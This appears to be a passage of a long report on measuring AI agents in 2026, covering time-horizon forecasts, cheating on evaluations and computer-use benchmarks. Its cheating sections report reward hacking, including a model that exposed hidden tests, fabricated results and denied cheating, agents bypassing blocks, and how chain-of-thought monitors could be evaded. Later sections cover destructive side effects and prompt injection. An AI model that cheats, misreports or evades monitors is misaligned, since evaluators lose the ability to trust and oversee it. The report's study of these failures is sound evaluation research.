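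If large projects are mostly bundles of jobs lasting a week or two, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and written records would replace a project leader's overall understanding. The time horizon would then rise sharply with little further gain in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without understanding the whole might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a job counts as long only if adding people can't shorten it.

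If few 200-hour tasks meet METR's rule against work that splits into independent pieces, METR may struggle to fill the upper end of its suite. It might then have too few tasks to test the forecast for July 2027.

The last condition is political. The extrapolation assumes that no government or group of companies deliberately slows development.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have erred in both directions, but in 2025 their errors were mostly overestimates. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published that spring, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of the year. In August, a commenter in the discussion of the results on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5's was 25 minutes, so it would have to grow nearly tenfold in under five months. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the following February, had an 80% horizon of only a little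 over an hour. Greenblatt had also seen a reasonable case for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes on the suite then in use, and no model on METR's chart passed eight hours until six months later.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast was too low. The long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for a faster recent trend, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By November, the best measured horizon had reached about 40 hours, the top of that range. But Cotra's March revision, to more than 100 hours by the end of the year, now looks too high. Going from 40 to 100 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the central rate and almost three at the fastest rate in the interval. Only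 a model far above the trend could reach 100 hours in December. Cotra made the revision just after Claude Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the horizon of the model used as the starting point for the January forecast, and seems to have given too much weight to one large and very uncertain jump.

Zero Shot Press' self-published book *The Autonomous Frontier* did better with a cruder method. It assumed the best horizon would keep doubling every three months, as it just had between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, though it called the exercise dangerous. It predicted 10 hours by spring 2026, which came true in February, and 40 hours by early 2027. The second date is a mistake, since doubling every three months from 4 hours 49 minutes gives 40 hours after about nine months, around the end of August 2026. The corrected forecast is even closer, because GPT-6 Astra was in use by early September. One success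 proves little for a method based on two data points, and METR had changed its tasks twice in the meantime.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would begin slowing in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. Seven-month doublings from February's 12-hour horizon would have given about 24 hours by September. The actual figure was about 40 hours, which corresponds to a doubling roughly every four months, although the February and September figures come from different suites. The paper was wrong about when the slowdown would begin, but its forecast has a year left to run and its argument about computing budgets still stands.

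The same post made a second, conditional prediction that has held up less well. If the fast pace continued, models would reach six-month horizons in early 2028, which would probably be enough for AI companies to speed up their research about twofold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic had already sped up twofold, when the best public models had horizons of about one week. Either much shorter horizons than the post supposed are enough to accelerate research, or METR's estimate is too high.

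Another forecast covered models that must answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning (called chain of thought, or CoT). This matters for oversight because people can read written reasoning but not what happens inside the network. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, predicted that the 50% horizon for such answers would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. On that estimate, GPT-6 Astra passed the horizon predicted for 2028 more than a year early, and may also have passed the one predicted for the end of the decade.

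The estimate depends heavily on an assumption, because this test had also saturated. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. A simple fit to the short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 150 minutes, with no meaningful upper limit. To constrain the curve, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail all of them, which cut the estimate to 19 minutes. A commenter objected that nothing in the data supports this assumption. The researchers replied that it would be surprising if a model could do a 32-hour task without writing anything down, and that GPT-6 Astra fails many much shorter puzzles.

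Discarding the saturated benchmarks instead gives 9 minutes. This is probably too low, because it excludes the tests on which the model improved most, but it is still above the forecast. The least favourable estimate is only 2 to 3 minutes, the median across the 16 benchmarks that yield a usable horizon of their own. That is about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. However, the raw scores leave little doubt that the model improved greatly. Accuracy rose from 28% to 92% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of visual pattern puzzles, and from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics. The forecast was very likely too slow, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

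### Forecasts since November

The AI Futures Project was too bullish about time horizons in 2025, but in November 2026 it found that it had been too cautious about when AI would reach major milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029.

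Their main reason is METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turn this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which fits taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). By their reckoning, that is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways:

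| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much each point on Epoch's capabilities index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
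| Extrapolation of the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The forecasters have moved from the time horizon to measures taken inside AI companies as the starting point for all four extrapolations. These measures are closer to what the forecasters want to predict but much harder for outsiders to check.

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rest on figures from a single company and the earliest date rests on METR's estimate alone. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. The earliest date is also the most fragile. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, so keeping only the runs that match selects the model's most extreme settings.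 When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. They say they wrote the update quickly and reached no firm conclusion about why their model had failed.

Cotra reads METR's report in much the same way. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at roughly double the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Naam rejects such forecasts because horizons on real work inside the companies are much shorter than those on tests.

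The two kinds of forecast are hard to reconcile. METR's trend reaches a 200-hour horizon in July 2027, about the date the middle rows of the table give for AI replacing a company's entire research staff. A model with that horizon would still fail half of the five-week tasks in a suite of mostly clearly specified work. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, then either horizons will grow much faster than one doubling every 3.6 months, or a company can do without human researchers long before its models can reliably complete a five-week assignment.

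## Checking for cheating and unusable work

All of these horizons come from counting passes, and a pass can be misleading in two ways. The agent may have satisfied the checker without doing the task, which is called reward hacking, or cheating. In the Django example, an agent would be cheating if it rewrote the tests so that they always pass. The agent may also have done the task in a form that nobody would use. If it wrote forty tangled lines instead of the one-line fix, the code could pass the tests, but the project's maintainers would probably send it back.

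Training on automatic checks encourages both cheating and unusable work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning strengthens successful cheating as well as honest work. It cites an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, set up conflicts between what people had asked the model o3 for and what the grading program would reward. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training continued.

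Unusable work has more to do with what the checks omit. A program can run a test in seconds, but it can't easily judge whether documentation is clear or whether the next programmer will understand the code, so training on automatic scores does little to improve either. METR's *Research Update* (2025) therefore predicted that models would do better at work a program can score than at other work.

### One set of runs, three horizons

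On 26 June, METR (2026) published its clearest case of cheating, which it found while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the January suite before the model's release. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, R&D World reported.

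The model's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | beyond 270 hours | none given |

The last figure is at least 24 times the first. That is 4.6 doublings, or more than sixteen months of progress at the pace METR estimated in November.

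METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for anyone deciding what to delegate. A client who pays for a faster program has no use for one that copies the expected answer. But the agent might have done some of the tasks it cheated on properly if the shortcut had been closed, so 11.3 hours may underestimate its ability. METR was also assessing whether the model could fully automate AI research, and for that purpose an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

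Leaving the runs out avoids guessing what the agent could have done, but it probably biases the results because agents are unlikely to cheat at random. Rogero reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, many of the discarded runs would otherwise have been failures, and the remaining runs overstate the model's ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The resulting interval extends to about five and a half years of full-time work.

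Stealing an answer may be no harder on a twenty-hour task than on a two-hour one, so human working time stops measuring difficulty when cheats count as successes. The resulting figure of 270 hours is also nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. Counting cheats still has some merit, because finding a hole in a test environment takes skill and instructions don't always make clear which routes are forbidden. The figure also shows how high the estimate could go if the model had been able to do honestly everything it cheated on.

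METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Even the lowest depends on how much cheating the reviewers caught, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have produced a different horizon. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

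Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11.3 hours put GPT-5.6 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, a ranking that holds only if cheating counts as failure.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case, but earlier models had cheated too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. The strongest models' time horizons depend heavily on those few tasks, so misjudging a handful of runs can change the estimates substantially.

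### How reviewers find cheating

Evaluating one model takes about a thousand runs, some of them very long, so METR's reviewers read and rescore only the runs that automatic and manual checks have flagged. A passing run that isn't flagged still counts as a pass.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read each run in full, including the agent's reasoning, and label both the run and its individual actions. Its researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it misses. Because the monitor misses some cases, AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. Asking agents whether they cheated is not much use. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks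 cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

The agent's written reasoning helps more, though not always. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale in the reasoning. If developers penalize a model in training for what a monitor finds in its reasoning, the model may learn to disguise the reasoning and keep cheating. METR credited OpenAI for avoiding such training. It added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

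Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched its own logs with a language-model tool and found two kinds of cheating: using leaked solutions and gaming the grader. The second is plainly cheating, but the first is less clear-cut. In June, the coding company Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software repairs. The model classified 63% of the successful repairs as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out, according to Rogero. A professional who found an existing fix online would be right to use it, but those passes are very weak evidence that the agent can repair something nobody has repaired before.

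Neither instructions nor barriers reliably prevent cheating. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. It was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. When Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, where many known solutions are available, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

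*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes the opposite approach and deliberately plants shortcuts in the tasks. A program can recognize when an agent takes one, so the count doesn't depend on a human or a language model reading the run correctly. This measures how readily agents take the planted shortcuts, but it can't show that a pass on another test was honest.

Cheating can also spread between agents that are tested together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". Rescoring the original run is therefore not enough if other agents have already seen the cheat.

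### Cheating rates in December 2026

The newest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and gives some of the rates below.

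| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom results is far too large to be noise, but small differences mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

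Newer models tend to cheat less in this table. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It is still unclear whether cheating generally declines as models improve, because Rogero finds that studies disagree. Cursor saw more cheating from stronger models, except in the GPT series, while stronger models cheated less on SpecBench, another benchmark.

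These rates also don't show how many of the passes on METR's chart were free of cheating. Gray Swan's definition is wider than METR's and includes crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using, which is bad conduct but not an attempt to fool a test. Gray Swan's tasks are also ordinary, whereas Thaman found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. The 0.8% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is good news for its users, but it is much less useful for predicting what the model would do thirty hours into a task it can't solve.

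### Work that passes but that nobody would use

Work can pass automatic tests without cheating and still be unusable. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compared automatic scores with full human grading on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed (±19 percentage points). Researchers then read 15 of its code changes in full and found none that a maintainer could accept as it stood.

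That result is weaker than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 had already failed the tests, leaving only four false successes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one didn't do the job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each change that passed, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole task. So the passing work had some value but still wasn't finished.

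METR (2026) provided stronger evidence on this question in March with a larger study. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects in which a change passes if it satisfies the project's own tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the problems, and asked whether they would accept each one. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written the code.

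The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds over time, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% acceptance would get 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading.

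Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as needless length or ignoring the project's conventions, but in some cases the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't work. Claude Opus 4 got more changes past the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many failed on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

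When METR fitted horizons to the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes by automatic grading and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. The data don't justify shrinking every horizon by the same factor, which would turn GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours into six or seven. The tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so both fits involve extrapolation, and mature open-source projects have stricter standards than much other software. If the factor were constant, the doubling time would stay the same. METR found that improvement was 9.6 percentage points a year slower under human review, but the difference was only weakly significant and mostly disappeared when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

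The comparison was also unfair to the agents because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The study favored the agents in other ways, since the maintainers ignored missing tests and METR removed leftover debugging files before they looked. Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions, and OpenAI warns that this can happen when tests written to confirm one particular change are too strict. In METR's small check of failed changes, this happened on one problem out of 27.

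The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Repeating the study with current models would not settle how much has changed, because SWE-bench Verified scores increasingly reflect how much of the test a model saw in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting them for this reason. The best recent evidence comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong (2026) tested six models in November on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index.

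## Testing the use of computers and software tools

The tasks behind METR's time horizons come mainly from software engineering, where an agent can do almost everything by typing commands. Office work is often spread across several tools designed for human users. For example, the evidence for one expense claim may be in an inbox, a bank's website and an old form. Agents have improved quickly at operating such software, but even the best ones leave most tasks unfinished on the longest screen-based test.

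### Three ways to operate a program

Suppose an agent has to add a row to a spreadsheet. It can type a command to run a short script that opens the file and writes the row. It can call a function such as "add row" through the program's interface, with the values filled in. Or it can work from the screen. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model names a point to click or text to type, a program moves the mouse or presses the keys, and the harness sends a new screenshot.

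Commands suit language models because both the request and the result are text, and one script can replace hundreds of clicks. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that on an older desktop test, an agent that couldn't see the screen was about as accurate as one that could, and took half as many steps. The usual mistake is to produce a file that satisfies the script but not the person who has to use it. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 was supposed to append approved purchases to an order form, but it edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. In another, a tutorial called for editable slide objects, but GPT-5.5 delivered a series of finished images.

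Direct calls are usually the most efficient and exact method, but an agent can use only the functions that the program's developers have exposed. It must also choose among many functions and notice when a call returns an error. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which presents a test called Toolathlon, found that all the models it tested struggled to use long contexts and keep track of tool errors.

An agent that works through the screen can use any program a person can, and the screen is often the only place to see a layout or the shape of a chart. Working this way is also slow and expensive. When Li and colleagues restricted agents to the screen, the screenshots filled the context window before the tasks ended. Screenshots also go out of date. In a hotel-booking task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a pop-up moves continuously around the page, so the close button may have moved by the time the agent clicks.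 Reasoning longer about the screenshot adds to the delay. Claude Opus 4.7 did get past the pop-up in one run.

Agents that can use both the screen and non-visual methods, such as code, program interfaces and files, combine them in different proportions. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on the non-visual methods, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between the two.

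### The main tests

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* has 369 tasks on a real desktop with ordinary programs. Agents click, type, scroll and drag, and a script then checks the computer's final state (Epoch AI, *OSWorld*). XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a version with corrected tasks and checks. *OSWorld 2.0* is a separate test of much longer jobs, with 31 imitation websites for services such as email, banking and team chat. Jobs have an average of 27 checkpoints each, and the test reports both the share of jobs fully completed and a partial score.

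*Terminal-Bench* (2026) tests agents on command-line tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and automatic tests. Toolathlon tests agents on 32 applications that they operate through tool calls, with about 27 turns per task. Its instructions are as vague as real users' requests, and the results are checked automatically.

WeaveBench includes only tasks that require both a graphical interface and the command line. In one, the agent spots a spike in errors on a dashboard, edits the web server's configuration file, and returns to the dashboard to check whether the errors have stopped. A language model judges the files, screenshots and record of the run, and a score of 80% or more counts as a pass.

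In the table, the original human score comes from systems-analysis.ru, a reference site. The latest results come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Steel's leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*, R&D World (2026) for Terminal-Bench 2.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

| Test | Tasks | Human yardstick | Best at release | Latest best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (2024), now OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 72.4% of tasks | 12.2% | 90.2% (August 2026) |
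| *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) | 108 | median time of 1.6 hours | 20.6% finished | 41.7% finished, on modified tasks (September 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (November 2025), now 2.1 | 89 | a written solution for each task | under 65% | 88.0% (June 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (summer 2026), now 4.0 | 74, now 66 | a reference solution for each task | 34.4% | 57.9% (September 2026) |
| Toolathlon (October 2025) | 108 | – | 38.6% | – |
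| WeaveBench (June 2026) | 114 | an expert's run of each task | 41.2% | – |

A written solution shows that someone can do the task, but not how often a typical person would succeed. Only the first row has a human success rate to compare with the agents' scores, and that comparison is rough because people took the test before XLANG Lab corrected it.

### Which tests are saturated

OSWorld-Verified is saturated. In June, four Anthropic models in R&D World's table scored between 83.4% and 85.4%, too close to rank. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is close to saturation. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.0%, or 79.0% if tasks count as failures when it refused and an older model took over.

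The harder version restored the differences between models. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 fell from 83.8% on version 2.1 to 33.8% on version 3.0, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 78.9% to 21.1%. The new tasks include circuit designs, music scores and mechanical parts as well as code. Terminal-Bench soon had to revise this version too. For version 4.0, it removed eight tasks, fixed 19 others and gave agents eight hours per task. It removed two of the eight because every current model solved them in all five attempts. Some of the rise to 57.9% therefore comes from changes to the test. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Fable 5 scores 44.5% on version 4.0, nearly 11 points more than on version 3.0.

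WeaveBench and Toolathlon were far from saturated at release, but the models tested then are now several generations old. AutomationBench provides more recent evidence on working across applications. Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) describes it as a simulation of multi-step office tasks. OpenAI reports a score of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released earlier the same summer. If scores keep rising at that pace, the test will soon stop being difficult.

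WeaveBench scores depend heavily on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 41.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 scored 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. A model's poor score in an unfamiliar harness is therefore weak evidence about its ability.

The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of tasks when Li and colleagues had a judge look only at the finished files, but 33.3% when the whole run was checked for faked evidence and other shortcuts. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which follows the standard WeaveBench procedure, uses Claude Opus 4.7 as its judge. If Li and colleagues also used Opus 4.7, the top-scoring model graded its own work.

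Clicking in the wrong place was among the main causes of failure on OSWorld when it appeared in 2024. On WeaveBench, misreading the screen accounted for less than 4% of the failures of three leading models, while stopping too early accounted for 18%.

### Partial credit and finished jobs

Companies often quote partial scores on *OSWorld 2.0*, which can be much higher than the share of tasks an agent finishes. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Steel lists an agent from the company Simular with a similar partial score, 73.0%, but it finished only 28.25% of its tasks. The completion rate matters more for work such as filing an expense claim, because an accounts department will probably return a form that is only partly correct.

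Long checklists are hard to complete even for a careful agent. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would pass all of them in only 44% of jobs (0.97 to the power 27). In practice the errors cluster, so some runs have none and others have many. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% in June. If its errors were independent, it would have finished almost no jobs, but it finished 20.6%.

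Completion rates also fall as jobs get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Under this strict scoring, neither model reached 50% even on the shortest group, so a 50% time horizon on these tasks would be under 45 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The scoring explains part of the difference, because one missed checkpoint out of 27 is enough to fail a job. Even so, a horizon measured mostly on software tasks is weak evidence of how long an agent can work in an office system.

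Costs fell faster than completion rates rose over the summer. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt in its best setting, or roughly $350 per finished job. Simular reports a cost of $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per finished job. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per job in OpenAI's simulation, less than half the median human time.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

One job in *OSWorld 2.0* asks an agent to claim the costs of a conference and a talk at Stanford. The instructions tell it to follow a policy document, find the receipts in an email inbox, check the charges against a bank account, and copy personal details from an earlier claim. One agent's run went like this:

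1. By step 9 the agent had read the policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense. Airfare, for example, is 10120.
2. From step 10 it searched the inbox for flight tickets and receipts. A receipt for four nights near Stanford listed a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, and only the total belonged on the form.
3. At step 139 it opened the earlier claim to find the employee number and cost center, which appear nowhere else.
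4. At step 249 it filtered the bank transactions by "Travel" and matched two flights and two stays to the receipts.
5. At step 274 it switched to commands and ran a script that assembled three documents of evidence.
6. From step 290 it filled in the form, with five lines of expenses, and at step 492 it submitted the claim.

The claim scored 0.76. The agent had entered the wrong location for some daily allowances and left images out of the attachments. It had seen the details it needed hundreds of steps before it filled in the form, and it submitted the claim without properly checking the result against the policy. None of the clicks involved was difficult. Agents on this test rarely look for their own mistakes, and for every model, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of the effort.

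Information that changes during a job causes similar trouble. In the purchase-order task, a manager sends new messages while the agent is working. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact, unlike GPT-5.5, but missed an approval that arrived late. Once agents had built an early decision into their plans, they often kept to it despite later evidence.

### Waiting and watching

Most tests reward constant activity, but many errands consist mainly of waiting, such as for concert tickets to go on sale. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle such waiting with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, where a script plays back events over ten minutes. In 38 tasks the agent only has to watch for an event and report it, such as a share reaching a certain price. In 42 it also has to act, such as by opening messages to look for an attachment or applying for a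 job. In the other 20 the event never happens, and the agent passes if it is still watching when the time runs out. A database query or the timing of the report decides whether the agent succeeded.

Maldaner and colleagues gave each model one of two waiting tools. One pauses for a set time. The other checks the page every second and wakes the agent when a change seems to match what the agent is waiting for.

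| Model and tool | Event never happens | Watch and report | Watch and act | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, page watcher | 95% | 92% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, pause | 70% | 76% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, page watcher | 95% | 63% | 12% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, pause | 100% | 53% | 14% | 46% |

An agent that did nothing would score 20%, so GPT-4o's totals overstate its performance. The page watcher helped GPT-5.4 with reporting but not with acting, probably because the watcher can't detect changes inside an unopened message.

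With the pause tool, GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up early and reported that nothing had happened yet, as though that completed the task. It also tended to wake every few seconds to check, and each check cost money. When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, the agent completed 56 tasks at a median cost of $4.65 with the pause tool, and 69 at a median cost of $0.48 with the page watcher. The page watcher is a small piece of software, so much of this weakness is in the harness and easy to fix. The test used GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, and newer models may handle waiting better. But 40-minute tests are a poor guide to performance on real waits, which last for days or weeks.

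### Errors that cannot be undone

A benchmark resets its computer after every run, so deleting the wrong file does no lasting harm. Outside a test, an agent can't easily undo a payment or take back a published password. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore checks some tasks separately for harmful side effects. One agent exposed a secret access key when it uploaded a project. Another saw that a computer had 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. A third repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

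In these cases the agents continued with the task when they should have stopped or asked. Asking worked in one visa-related application, where Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate for $12,000 was too small, asked the simulated user, and received a corrected one for $18,000 before submitting the form. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications. But only 6 of the 108 tasks test whether an agent asks, so an agent can score well without asking.

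OpenAI has an internal test made of computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behavior. Lower rates are better:

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

Review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harm by four-fifths, so a cautious harness can prevent many of a model's harmful mistakes. The rates don't measure the chance of harm on ordinary tasks, because OpenAI picked tasks that were likely to go wrong. OpenAI also designed the test, and its own newest model ranks first on it.

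Hostile text in a web page or email is another danger, because it enters the same prompt as the user's instructions and a model may follow it as if the user had written it. An attacker could use this to make an agent forward private messages or change a payment. An agent with permission only to read has fewer ways to cause damage than one that can also send messages and buy things. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra include rates for unwanted side effects and for getting around restrictions, but no separate rate for this kind of attack. The success rates on OSWorld and the other tests don't measure it either, since they only show how often an agent completes its task.

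### Personal agents

Companies now sell these abilities to the public. *OSWorld 2.0* describes commercial agents such as Claude Cowork as browsing the web, managing files, running code and operating desktop programs for users. OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra available to paying ChatGPT users in September 2026, and says it can fill in online forms, update customer records, organize a calendar, draft email summaries and install software. When a request is unclear, the agent can ask a question and continue with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions but is supposed to wait before making consequential decisions. Other software monitors its reasoning and actions and may pause a task until the user reviews it.

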